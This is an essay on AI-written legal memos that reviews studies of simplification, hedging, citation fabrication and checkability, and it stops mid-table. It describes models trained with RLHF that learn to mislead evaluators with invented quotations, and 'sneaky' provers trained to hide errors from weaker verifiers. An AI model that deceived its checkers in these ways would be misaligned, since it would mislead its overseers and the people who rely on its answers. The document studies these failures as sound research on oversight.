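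A study of insurance contracts links shortening to lost meaning more directly. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 French-language clauses from Quebec, which cut their average length from about 19 words to 14. Five law students then rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplified version preserved legal meaning, which the researchers defined as conveying details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. This standard is stricter than preserving everyday meaning. Most people would accept "vehicle" as a synonym for "automobile", but in Quebec law a bicycle is a vehicle and not an automobile, so the swap could change what a policy covers.

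The students disagreed so widely that their average rating means little. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that three of them gave an average of 7.6 and the other two 4.3. Even so, the difference in length between a clause and its simplification correlated with the students' average ratings at 0.64, better than any of the measures of similar meaning that Baral tried. Baral attributes this to the students taking off a point for each error, the most common of which was an omission. Shortening a sentence is also one of the easiest ways to improve its Flesch-Kincaid grade, so training on the grade would encourage the kind of edit that these students marked down.

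Models also lose hedges, the words that mark how sure a writer is. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" and sorted the phrases into five levels of certainty. Three models from 2025 then rewrote the documents in plain language for patients. They kept between 33% and 48% of the conditions mentioned. Of those they kept, only 34% to 39% had the same level of certainty as before, and 43% to 45% had become definite statements. Changes in the other direction were rare, at 2% or less.

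The models did somewhat better when they summarized the same documents for other clinicians, preserving the level of certainty for 43% to 46% of the conditions they kept. Lack of understanding doesn't seem to be the main problem, since one of the models was right 78% of the time when Du and colleagues asked it to classify single phrases by certainty.

These figures may exaggerate the losses. Du and colleagues used software to find the phrases, and two of them checked a sample by hand and found that 82% of the software's choices were correct. The software searched the rewritten text for medical terms, so it could have missed a condition that a model had put into everyday words. Still, the pattern would be dangerous in a legal memo. A model could shorten "A court might treat the emails as an agreement to suspend the deadline" to "The emails suspended the deadline", which is easier to read and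 could persuade a tenant to wait.

Policy papers depend on research findings, and models tend to overstate these too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. It counted a claim as broad if it dropped the numbers, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, "rents rose in the two cities that capped deposits" might become "deposit caps raise rents". For medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad claim were nearly five times as high for the models as for expert writers.

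Asking for accuracy didn't prevent overgeneralization and may have made it worse. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim. ChatGPT-4o's summaries contained a broad claim in 65 cases after a simple request, and in 80 cases after a prompt that told it to avoid inaccuracies. But the three Claude models didn't make broad claims significantly more often than the original abstracts did, so a fluent summary doesn't have to overgeneralize.

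### Training on human approval

A developer might reward a model for answers that readers approve of, instead of using a readability formula. Approval is much harder to game than a grade-level score, because readers would reject a memo full of random full stops. Developers commonly do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict those judgments, and then train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

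The best-known evidence that this can backfire comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models to write computer programs and to answer questions about long stories, with an argument for each answer. Both tasks had known correct answers. People approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often than before, but the outputs were hardly more often correct.

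People also became worse at catching errors. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% before training to 65% after it with one reward model, and from 47% to 70% with another. On the programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Evaluators described consistent but false arguments with invented or selective quotations. They had the story in front of them but only three minutes to judge each answer, which was far too little time to read it all. A tenant who could open the Tenancy Deposits Act but has no time to study it is in a similar position.

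Training for approval didn't make the programs easier to read, either. After training, the incorrect programs had a more tangled structure, so evaluators relied on a few tests, which the programs often passed.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later found serious problems in the experiment's code. It cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model never received the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, but their paper hadn't mentioned it.

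Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. With the newer model but without the story text, accuracy stayed close to guessing. They didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the improved answers better. They also noted that a strict length limit might have encouraged dense code, which could explain why the programs became harder to read.

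The original figures are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. Their results also suggest that approval is a useful target when both the model and its judge have the evidence, because under those conditions it taught the model to answer correctly. For the deposit memo, the evidence is the Act and the judgment in *Hale v. Orme*, and a reader who approves the memo without opening either can reward only how convincing it sounds.

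Legal knowledge doesn't fully solve the problem, because an overall rating can hide errors that the same rater would find on a closer look. In Le's study, the same five students rated accuracy and identified errors. They gave Claude 3 Opus the highest accuracy ratings but also found the most errors in its output. This may be partly because clarity made up a fifth of the accuracy score. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, the committee that marked AI-written judgments graded language and law separately, so its praise for the models' style did not hide the zero it gave every model for legal provisions.

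### Readability with a safeguard

These failures come from rewarding ever greater readability, or from rewarding approval by people who don't have the evidence. A developer could use readability more modestly, as a minimum standard. If any text at grade 6 or below passes and a lower grade earns nothing extra, the chatbot can split the correct draft in two, reach grade 5.9 and have no reason to simplify further. California's plain jury instructions suggest that legal text can be this simple without obvious harm, but judges and lawyers had checked their wording. The minimum standard alone doesn't protect the exception, because a draft that omits the exception also passes.

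The proposal is therefore to reward readability only when a separate check finds that the meaning has been preserved. The simplest safeguard is to tell the models to keep uncertain statements uncertain. When Du and colleagues did this, the share of conditions in the plain-language versions that kept their level of certainty rose by 7 to 10 percentage points but remained below half.

Another approach is to look for missing content and put it back. In *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI*, Nandiraju, Leroy and colleagues (2025) simplified 50 medical texts with GPT-4, used software to list the medical terms that had disappeared, and had GPT-4 restore them. Restoring every term brought the texts closest to the originals, with a similarity of 0.92 out of 1. Restoring the three terms that GPT-4 considered most important gave 0.88, hardly better than the 0.86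 from three terms chosen at random. So the method is better at detecting missing terms than at identifying which ones matter. Because it searches for specialist terms, it could also miss an ordinary word, such as "unless", on which a legal exception may depend.

Similarity is itself a doubtful test of legal meaning. Baral made 373 small edits to sentences from two Quebec statutes, each changing the legal effect, such as replacing "must" with "may", while leaving about 93% of the words the same. On a scale where an identical sentence scores 1 and an unrelated one 0, scores on seven common similarity measures fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. A model rewarded for both readability and similarity could reverse a tenant's rights with almost no drop in its reward.

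Entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, did far better. When Baral required each sentence to follow from the other, the average score fell by 0.67. A language model acting as judge was in between, giving the altered sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10. It was especially lenient toward edits that turned "may" into "must", which averaged 8.02. Much of this leniency came from the marking scheme, which took off one point per error, however serious. With a simpler instruction, the judge became about as sensitive as the entailment model.

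This is the most encouraging evidence for the safeguard, but a reward would also need to accept harmless rewordings, which Baral didn't test. A check that catches these edits might also reject good simplifications. One reason to worry is that the entailment model's average score was only 0.78 even when a sentence was paired with itself. Its scores also agreed with the law students' ratings of the insurance clauses much less closely than the language model's did (0.40 compared with 0.76). Baral recommends using such measures to decide which clauses a person should review, not to certify that a clause is safe to publish.

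None of these experiments trained a model for both readability and preserved meaning, so the case for combining them rests on how well each works separately. A model trained against a meaning check might also learn to exploit the check's flaws, as it would with a readability formula. Even a perfect check would only compare the plain version with the draft it came from. The original deposit memo already had the wrong time limit, so a faithful simplification would repeat the error in words the tenant could follow more easily.

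## Legibility as checkability: what was achieved in mathematics

A developer could instead reward a model for making its errors easy to find. Kirchner and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in 2024, using grade-school word problems like this one: if Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, how old is the father? (He is 45.) Current models solve such problems easily, but because the answers are known, the experiment could test whether readers can tell a model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

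The prover-verifier game borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover has to convince a weak verifier. In the game, the verifier is a much smaller language model than the prover. The hope is that if a weak model can check a solution, a person in a hurry can too.

### Completeness and soundness

Let *x* be a problem and *z* a proposed solution. The correctness indicator, **C**(*x*, *z*), is 1 if the final answer in *z* matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gives the solution a score *v*(*x*, *z*) from 0 to 1, its convincingness. For a helpful prover *h*, the two parts of checkability are then:

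- Completeness: for every problem *x*, **C**(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, *h*(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem *x* and every prover *p* in the same model family, if **C**(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 0.

As with hits and false alarms, neither condition is enough by itself, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Nobody can test every possible prover, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for a helpful prover that is usually right, and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and is hard to fool with a limited amount of training.

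### How the game works

The game repeats the same steps over several rounds:

1. The prover writes many solutions to problems with known answers, and some of the solutions are wrong.
2. The verifier learns from these examples to predict which solutions are correct.
3. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for solutions that are incorrect and convince the verifier.
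4. The new solutions, including the successful deceptions, go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same tricks stop working.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky prover's errors changed between rounds. In an early round, it correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. Two rounds later, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, but Shawna's age should be 3 × 3. A reader can catch the first error by checking the arithmetic, but has to go back to the problem to catch the second.

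In the formal version of the game, *h* and *s* are the helpful and sneaky solutions to a problem, and the averages are over all problems. The correctness indicator is in bold:

Verifier's reward = −½ × average of *L*(*v*(*h*), **C**(*h*)) − ½ × average of *L*(*v*(*s*), **C**(*s*))

Prover's reward = ½ × average of *r*(*v*(*h*), **C**(*h*)) + ½ × average of *r*(*v*(*s*), 1 − **C**(*s*))

*L* is a penalty that is zero only when the verifier's score equals the true label. The function *r* always gives a higher reward to a solution that fits its role than to one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it gives a higher reward to the more convincing one. The indicator appears in all four terms, but in the last it is subtracted from 1 because a sneaky solution fits its role when it is wrong.

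Kirchner and colleagues proved that, if the provers can be any function, the game has a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness can both be met. An outcome is stable when the verifier commits first, the provers respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing strategy. Real language models don't satisfy the assumption about provers, and training isn't guaranteed to find a stable outcome.

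The reward that worked best in practice also departs from the theory. Suppose the verifier scores a solution 0.8 above the average for other attempts at the same problem in the same role:

| Role | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sneaky | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution that doesn't score above average gets −1, whatever the prover's role and whether or not the answer is correct. So a helpful prover can lose more for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a convincing wrong one, which breaks the first rule.

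Training worked less well with a stricter reward that put correctness first. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this reward made helpful and sneaky solutions differ in style, and that the verifier could learn to recognize the styles without finding any errors. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly at the end of the first round but hardly at all in the last. A verifier that only recognizes style would have much the same weakness as a readability formula.

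The size of the verifier mattered too. Training went well when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training broke down at a ten-thousandth. One prover trained against a verifier that small gave a long, rambling response to the question about Shawna's father, with "385 dollars" as the answer. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the solutions became hard to read.

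### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover solely to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct.

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge each solution from the different provers, without a calculator or scratch paper. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. They also took longer to reach correct judgments.

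In the prover-verifier game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. The test included 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgments. About half the solutions were wrong, so a contractor who trusted every solution would have been right about half the time. Greater trust alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, though it is the main worry about the studies of easy wording.

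By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to check as those of the model before any of this training. That model had learned from human-written derivations, so its style was already clear. As accuracy rose, the game therefore preserved legibility but didn't improve it. The test also excluded problems on which the prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, which were about a third of the problems in each round.

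The evidence about deception is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot study with only ten contractors, who had a minute for each solution. They judged sneaky solutions fairly well at first, but less accurately in later training rounds. This may mean that errors too subtle for a small model are also hard for people to see. But the contractors saw the solutions in order of training round over about a month, so they may just have grown tired. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed for this reason.

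The same pilot included a prover with no assigned role that was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. This was the experiment's closest equivalent to rewarding a memo for sounding right. Contractors' ability to judge this prover's solutions did not change significantly over three rounds. The pilot therefore found no benefit, but with ten people and the same design flaws, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

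A prover trained to convince a small verifier eventually learned to score highly while getting fewer than 20% of its answers right. Larger verifiers resisted this better, some for an entire training run. But all the verifiers had learned from the answer key, including from the prover's latest mistakes after each round, so even training for convincingness alone relied on known answers.

### The legibility tax

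The legibility tax in this experiment was considerable, as the game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* puts the accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correctness alone.

One likely cause is that the prover works out the answer in the same text the reader uses to check it. Rough work that helps the prover find the answer may make the answer harder to check.

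A similar trade-off appears in models that nobody trained to be legible. Roytburg and colleagues took the reasoning of 12 openly available models, cut it off at various points and asked weaker models to finish the problem. They counted reasoning as more legible if it helped the weaker models reach the right answer. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for legibility. Across the models, accuracy and legibility had a moderate negative correlation of −0.39. But the most legible model was also the third most accurate, so the correlation doesn't make the trade-off inevitable.

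Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another make the solution checkable. Yegon Kim and Juho Lee did this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. A faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer.

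| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The 56.9% is weaker evidence than it seems that the tax has vanished. The translator's instructions included the solver's final answer and told the translator to end with it, so the translator could hardly lose accuracy. The 22.3% comes from Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary game, with different models and several changes to the training. They acknowledge that their prover could not do rough work before writing its proof, which may explain much of its poor performance.

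No people tested whether the translations are easier to check, and one published sample gives reason to doubt that they are. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver had shown every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which answer is right, a reader has to notice that the task is to find a total and do the addition.

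Kim and Lee present the shorter version as an improvement because it is more direct. In this example, though, the solver's original was easier to check. One sample can't show how often this happens, but a small verifier may not need a step that a person would want to see.

### Why the game needs an answer key

Both reward functions depend on the correctness indicator. Without it, the verifier has no labels to learn from, and nothing in the prover's reward distinguishes a helpful solution from a sneaky one, so the prover's two roles both reduce to being convincing.

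The decoupled game has the same problem, because the verifier's labels and the sneaky translator's role still depend on an answer key. The faithful translator doesn't need the key in the game's basic form, where it only has to agree with the solver. But in the version Kim and Lee trained, its reward also depended on the key, because it penalized persuasive translations of wrong answers.

For many legal memos there is no such key, and a wrong key may be worse than none. Suppose that whoever labels the memos on the tenant's deposit has also forgotten the one-year time limit, so the key marks a claim brought two years after the tenancy ended as in time. The game then rewards the helpful prover for arguing for the three-year limit and the sneaky prover for arguing that the claim is late. The sneaky prover's best argument is the one-year exception, which is correct. The verifier learns to reject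 that argument, so the game would train the models to hide the correct rule.

Even a correct key may not be enough, because the indicator measures only whether the final answer is right. Faulty reasoning seldom produces the right number in grade-school mathematics, but it will often produce the right answer to a question about a deadline, which has only two possible answers. For example, suppose the deposit memo quoted section 8 and did its arithmetic correctly but left out *Hale v. Orme*. It would say that the three years ended on 31 March 2026, so the tenant, who filed on 15 May, was too late. That conclusion is right, so the memo would count as correct. But it omits the exception, and it would mislead the next tenant who read it after 18 months into thinking there was plenty of time.

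Kirchner and colleagues say their method works wherever there is a finite set of labelled final answers, but will be less useful where known answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

### Attempts to do without one

In mathematics, researchers have found a way to produce more labels for training verifiers. By 2026, AI models were writing proofs of long-standing open problems, and few people could check those proofs. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label each step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Small verifiers trained on these labels did better than ones trained in the same way on a well-known set of human labels. Law has no equivalent program that could determine whether a court would accept an argument.

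Versions of the prover-verifier game outside mathematics have also relied on known correct answers. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the game to classification tasks. It builds on a framework where a helpful prover, Merlin, tries to convince the verifier of the correct label, while a deceptive prover, Morgana, tries to force a wrong answer. The verifier may also say "don't know", which would be a sensible option in law. But someone still has to know the correct label to tell which prover is Merlin and which is Morgana.

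Kirchner and colleagues propose three substitutes for an answer key. One is to train a model on many subjects with known answers, in the hope that it will also write checkable solutions in subjects without them. They trained on only one set of problems, so they couldn't test this.

Roytburg and colleagues found partial support for the idea. Models whose reasoning was relatively legible in mathematics also tended to be relatively legible on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers then planted errors in the reasoning and asked a small model to find them. In mathematics, when the reasoning was more legible, the small model caught more of the errors and its warnings were more often right. On the LSAT puzzles, its warnings were more often right, but it caught no more errors. On graduate-level science questions, legibility made no difference after the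 researchers controlled for length, probably because the small model didn't know enough science.

This pattern is discouraging for legal memos. An LSAT puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, and even there legibility didn't help the checker catch more mistakes. A memo depends on statutes and cases outside the text, which makes it more like the science questions. (These checkers were small models, and a lawyer knows far more law than they know science.)

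A second substitute is consistency, which means treating an answer as correct if the model gives it repeatedly. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 each of 198 difficult science questions eight times. It gave the same answer all eight times on 142 questions, and 12 of those answers were wrong. Consistency is a useful signal, but it can't reveal an error that the model always makes. If eight memos all omitted the one-year limit, they would still count as consistent. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a second model judge each step of a solution without seeing the answer, and uses its verdicts as training labels. This helps if the two models make different mistakes. If both models wrongly treat negotiation as always stopping the clock, the step will be labelled correct.

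The third substitute is convincingness. The pilot study found no benefit from it, and training models for approval can make evaluators worse at spotting wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues cite a more encouraging experiment by Khan and others, in which models trained only to be persuasive helped judges find the truth. But those models debated each other and relied mainly on verified quotations from a story, so the judges could use an opponent's objections and some reliable evidence.

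Kirchner and colleagues also suggested letting the verifier ask questions. Sedoc and colleagues tried this with existing models, without training them further. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and broke its argument into three to five claims. The verifier could accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim. An answer counted as reliable if the verifier accepted it and the prover had never changed it.

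With GPT-5.4 as prover and a smaller version of it as verifier, 97.6% of the "reliable" answers to the science questions were correct, compared with 62.8% of the rest. The method also helped on 79 very hard questions in the humanities and social sciences, the subjects tested that were closest to law. With a stronger pair of models, 61.9% of the reliable answers to these questions were correct, compared with 37.8% of the others, so nearly two in five reliable answers were still wrong.

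When a weaker pair was tested on the same very hard exam, the answers the verifier accepted were correct less often across all subjects than the ones it didn't, though the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the verifier challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess at all. A tenant reading a legal memo might well do the same.

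Detecting this reversal requires known answers, because nobody can see that accepted answers are less accurate without knowing which answers are correct. The same three researchers make this point in a later paper, but in the earlier one they say that the reversal shows, without any known answers, when the method has stopped working. A law office using the method would get its "reliable" labels without an answer key, but it would need one to find out whether the labels were right.

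In the later paper, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when such questioning can give a person a guarantee. Suppose a false claim would pass a properly conducted check with probability at most *q*, and the person conducts the check properly with probability at least *c*. Then a false claim passes this person's check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). If the person rejects the claim at the first failed check, requiring enough passed checks can bring the risk of accepting a false claim below any chosen level.

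The number of checks can be large. Suppose a claim depends on 100 requirements, one of which fails, and a reviewer picks requirements at random and checks them properly 90% of the time. Then *q* is 0.99, and the false claim passes each check with probability up to 0.991. The reviewer needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the claim to 5%. Each extra check also gives a careless reviewer another chance to reject a true claim.

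The calculation assumes a complete list of requirements. For the deposit memo, the requirements would have to include "no list of deductions was sent", and only someone who already knew the exception would add it. Zhang and colleagues also exclude contested judgments from their guarantees, because such judgments have no definite truth value.

Some theorists avoid this restriction by letting human judgments define what is correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a procedure in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a person settles the points that need judgment. It covers only problems that are sufficiently stable. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater and considers two settings. One has a stability condition, which requires that the final answer not change if a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong. The other requires the judgments to follow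 a simple algebraic formula. Legal conclusions often fail the stability condition. A memo on the deposit could get the dates, the quotation and the case right, but a single mistaken judgment about whether the landlord's letter counts as a "list of deductions" could still change the time limit from three years to one.

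## Claims that can be checked against a source

Premise 4, that reading the text is enough to catch the errors that matter, is mostly false for claims about sources, because a reader has to look outside the memo to check them. Clear prose helps with some of these checks but makes no difference to others.

| Claim | What the reader needs | Does clear prose help? |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A full citation or link, and a database that covers the court | No |
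| The quotation is exact | A searchable copy of the source | Only by marking which words are quoted |
| The cited page contains the point | A page number, and a copy with the same numbering | Hardly |
| The source supports the proposition | The relevant passage, and time to read it | Yes, if it makes the proposition definite |
| The statute is in force | The text as it stood on the relevant date | No |

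The memo states that in *Hale v. Orme* "the clock stops while landlord and tenant negotiate", which is definite enough that anyone who opens the judgment can see it is wrong. If the memo had stated only that "*Hale v. Orme* bears on the time limit", a reader could hardly have shown it to be false. But the vague sentence has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.8 and the definite one a grade of 8.5, so the sentence that is harder to check scores as easier to read.

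Rewording a quotation in plain language can also make it harder to check. A tenant can search the Tenancy Deposits Act for the exact words the memo puts in quotation marks and find in seconds that they aren't there. If a chatbot paraphrases section 8 in everyday words, the tenant can't search for the wording and has to read the section and judge whether the paraphrase is fair.

### How often chatbots invent cases

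Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, combined their own research with public datasets and identified over 1,000 court filings that contain fabricated citations. The number has grown every year. Many people expected better models to end the problem, so the researchers gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each once the default for free users. They checked the more than 8,000 resulting citations on Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

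The early GPT-3.5 models, the oldest in the test, fabricated about 25% of their citations. GPT-4o releases from mid-2024 lowered this to 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. The rise from the best GPT-4o release is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

Liu and colleagues wrote the prompts by working backwards from filings in which AI had already invented citations, so ordinary drafting may produce fewer of them. But they counted only the most obvious errors, and would not have counted the memo's false account of *Hale v. Orme*, because the case is real.

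Even a low fabrication rate matters in a document with many citations. If fabrications were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one at GPT-4o's rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and cite less famous cases, which take longer to check.

The best models of late 2026 may have nearly stopped inventing sources. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on questions from Thai court decisions. Answering from memory in tests up to November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 statute sections and invented none of them, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. The worst open-weight model invented 53% of the sections it cited. Thailand's statute book is much smaller than the body of American case law, so this doesn't establish that the same models have stopped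 inventing cases. It does suggest that chatbots will increasingly make errors like the one in the deposit memo, which misreports a real source.

### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues derived five categories from errors in real court filings, then tested whether AI systems could find examples of each. The last two columns show the share of errors that two of these systems caught.

| Error | Example | GPT-5 agent (August 2025 model) | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (2026 model) |
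|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which is not a case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | The name is *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, but the reference leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect page | The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the point | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | The quoted words don't appear in the case | 95.2% | 71.7% |
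| Misrepresented content | The case is real but doesn't support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The test collection has 1,300 excerpts. One thousand come from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeal courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots could have written them. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 excerpts are language models' statements of what a case decided, and 258 of them were wrong when checked against Westlaw. Altogether, 1,107 of the 4,499 citations contain an error.

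The GPT-5 agent could search CourtListener and the web, open judgments and take notes, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. It caught 84.4% of all the errors. Without these tools, the same model caught 58.2%. A model that had presumably learned a lot of case law in training could therefore catch many errors by reading alone, but it caught many more when it had access to the sources.

Only 40.8% of the passages that the GPT-5 agent flagged were really wrong (its precision). The F1 score combines recall and precision:

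*F1* = 2 × (0.408 × 0.844) / (0.408 + 0.844) = 0.55

For every 100 errors in the excerpts, the agent caught about 84 and raised about 122 false alarms. Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic that the researchers gave similar tools but different instructions, caught only about 63 but raised about 20 false alarms, for a higher F1 of 68.8%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a law office, where a missed error usually does more harm than a needless look-up.

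False alarms would also be a larger share of the flags in normal use, where fewer citations are likely to be wrong than in the collection, which had errors in about a quarter of them. The GPT-5 agent raised roughly four false alarms for every ten sound citations. In a brief with 50 citations and one error, it would probably find the error but also raise about 20 false alarms. A lawyer would then have 21 passages to look up instead of 50.

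Some of the scores in the table are probably higher than they would be for real fabrications. The researchers planted non-existent citations by using law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", which a checker can reject without looking for the case. Chatbots tend to invent a plausible volume and page of a real series. The planted misquotations were hard to spot but fairly harmless, since they replaced a word or two with synonyms. But the false quotation in the deposit memo changes the date on which the time limit starts.

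Liu and colleagues conclude that misrepresented content is the hardest error to detect across all systems. Their own results by category point to incorrect page numbers instead, which had the lowest detection rate for five of the six systems tested. (The exception was Qwen3.6-27B, by two percentage points.)

The GPT-5 agent also found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers in the original briefs. Most were typing errors, such as volume 587 for volume 567. One lawyer misquoted the court's phrase "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". A judge who read that brief closely, without checking the source, would have had no reason to doubt the quotation.

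### Why courts ask for page numbers

A pinpoint citation gives the exact page where a point appears. In 2024 a federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer who had left out such citations that it would "disregard citations to caselaw that are not supported by pinpoint citations".

Suppose the judgment in *Hale v. Orme* has 40 pages, and the passage on suspending the deadline is on page 14. If the memo gives the page number, a judge who doubts the claim can read that one page and see that the two sides had signed an agreement, rather than possibly having to read all 40. A lawyer who has read the judgment can add the number with little effort. One who hasn't must either read it or guess, and a wrong guess is easy to expose. The rule therefore moves the work of finding the passage from the judge, who has many briefs to read, to the person making the claim.

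The rule doesn't govern style, so it applies equally to a brief in dense legalese and to one that a twelve-year-old could follow. Following it would slightly worsen a readability score, since adding "at page 14" to the memo's sentence about *Hale v. Orme* raises the sentence's grade from 8.5 to 9.8. A developer who rewarded the lower grade would be rewarding the chatbot for omitting the page reference, which is the most useful part of the sentence.

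A page number helps readers check a citation only if they can get a copy that shows it. The official page numbers for many American cases come from commercial publishers, and free copies often lack them. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had either no usable text or no page numbers, which partly explains the agents' poor results on incorrect page numbers. Commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query, and the federal courts' system charges by the page.

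CourtListener, a free website, could not find about 10% of the citations in the original briefs. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that it couldn't find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, while GPT-5 looked elsewhere more often and flagged 25.0%. A tenant who can't find a real case on CourtListener could easily assume the citation is wrong and drop a good argument.

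How easily a reader can look up a source depends on public policy as well as on the writer. The non-profit CanLII publishes judgments from all Canadian courts for free, so a Canadian tribunal could say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Canadian decisions also number their paragraphs, so a pinpoint citation works in any copy. American courts could do the same for the tenant at less cost than teaching every chatbot to write more plainly.

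### When the right page is already open

After finding the cited page, a reader still has to decide whether it supports the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested this step separately by giving AI models both a legal passage and the text of the source it cited. The passages came from American court opinions and briefs. Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one in some passages and changed only the page number in others.

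The 14 model configurations, the newest from early 2026, caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. These models were given the text and still approved many pages that didn't support the claim, so missing page numbers can't be the whole reason that Liu and colleagues' agents did badly on this error.

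In one example, the citation for a lawyer's point about reading statements in context led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something it doesn't contain. A lawyer who read only this clear explanation would have been falsely reassured. GPT-5 gave a false assurance of this kind in about two thirds of its misses.

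A simple text search would have caught many of these misses. When GPT-5 wrongly approved a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. A model judging whether the page is about the right topic can miss that.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely for being on topic. They caught more errors but also rejected more sound citations, and Verma concludes that the prompt made them more skeptical without making them more selective. The formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and response bias (*c*) allow a check on this. For court opinions, they give:

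| Model and prompt | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 60.6% | 34.9% | 0.66 | 0.06 |
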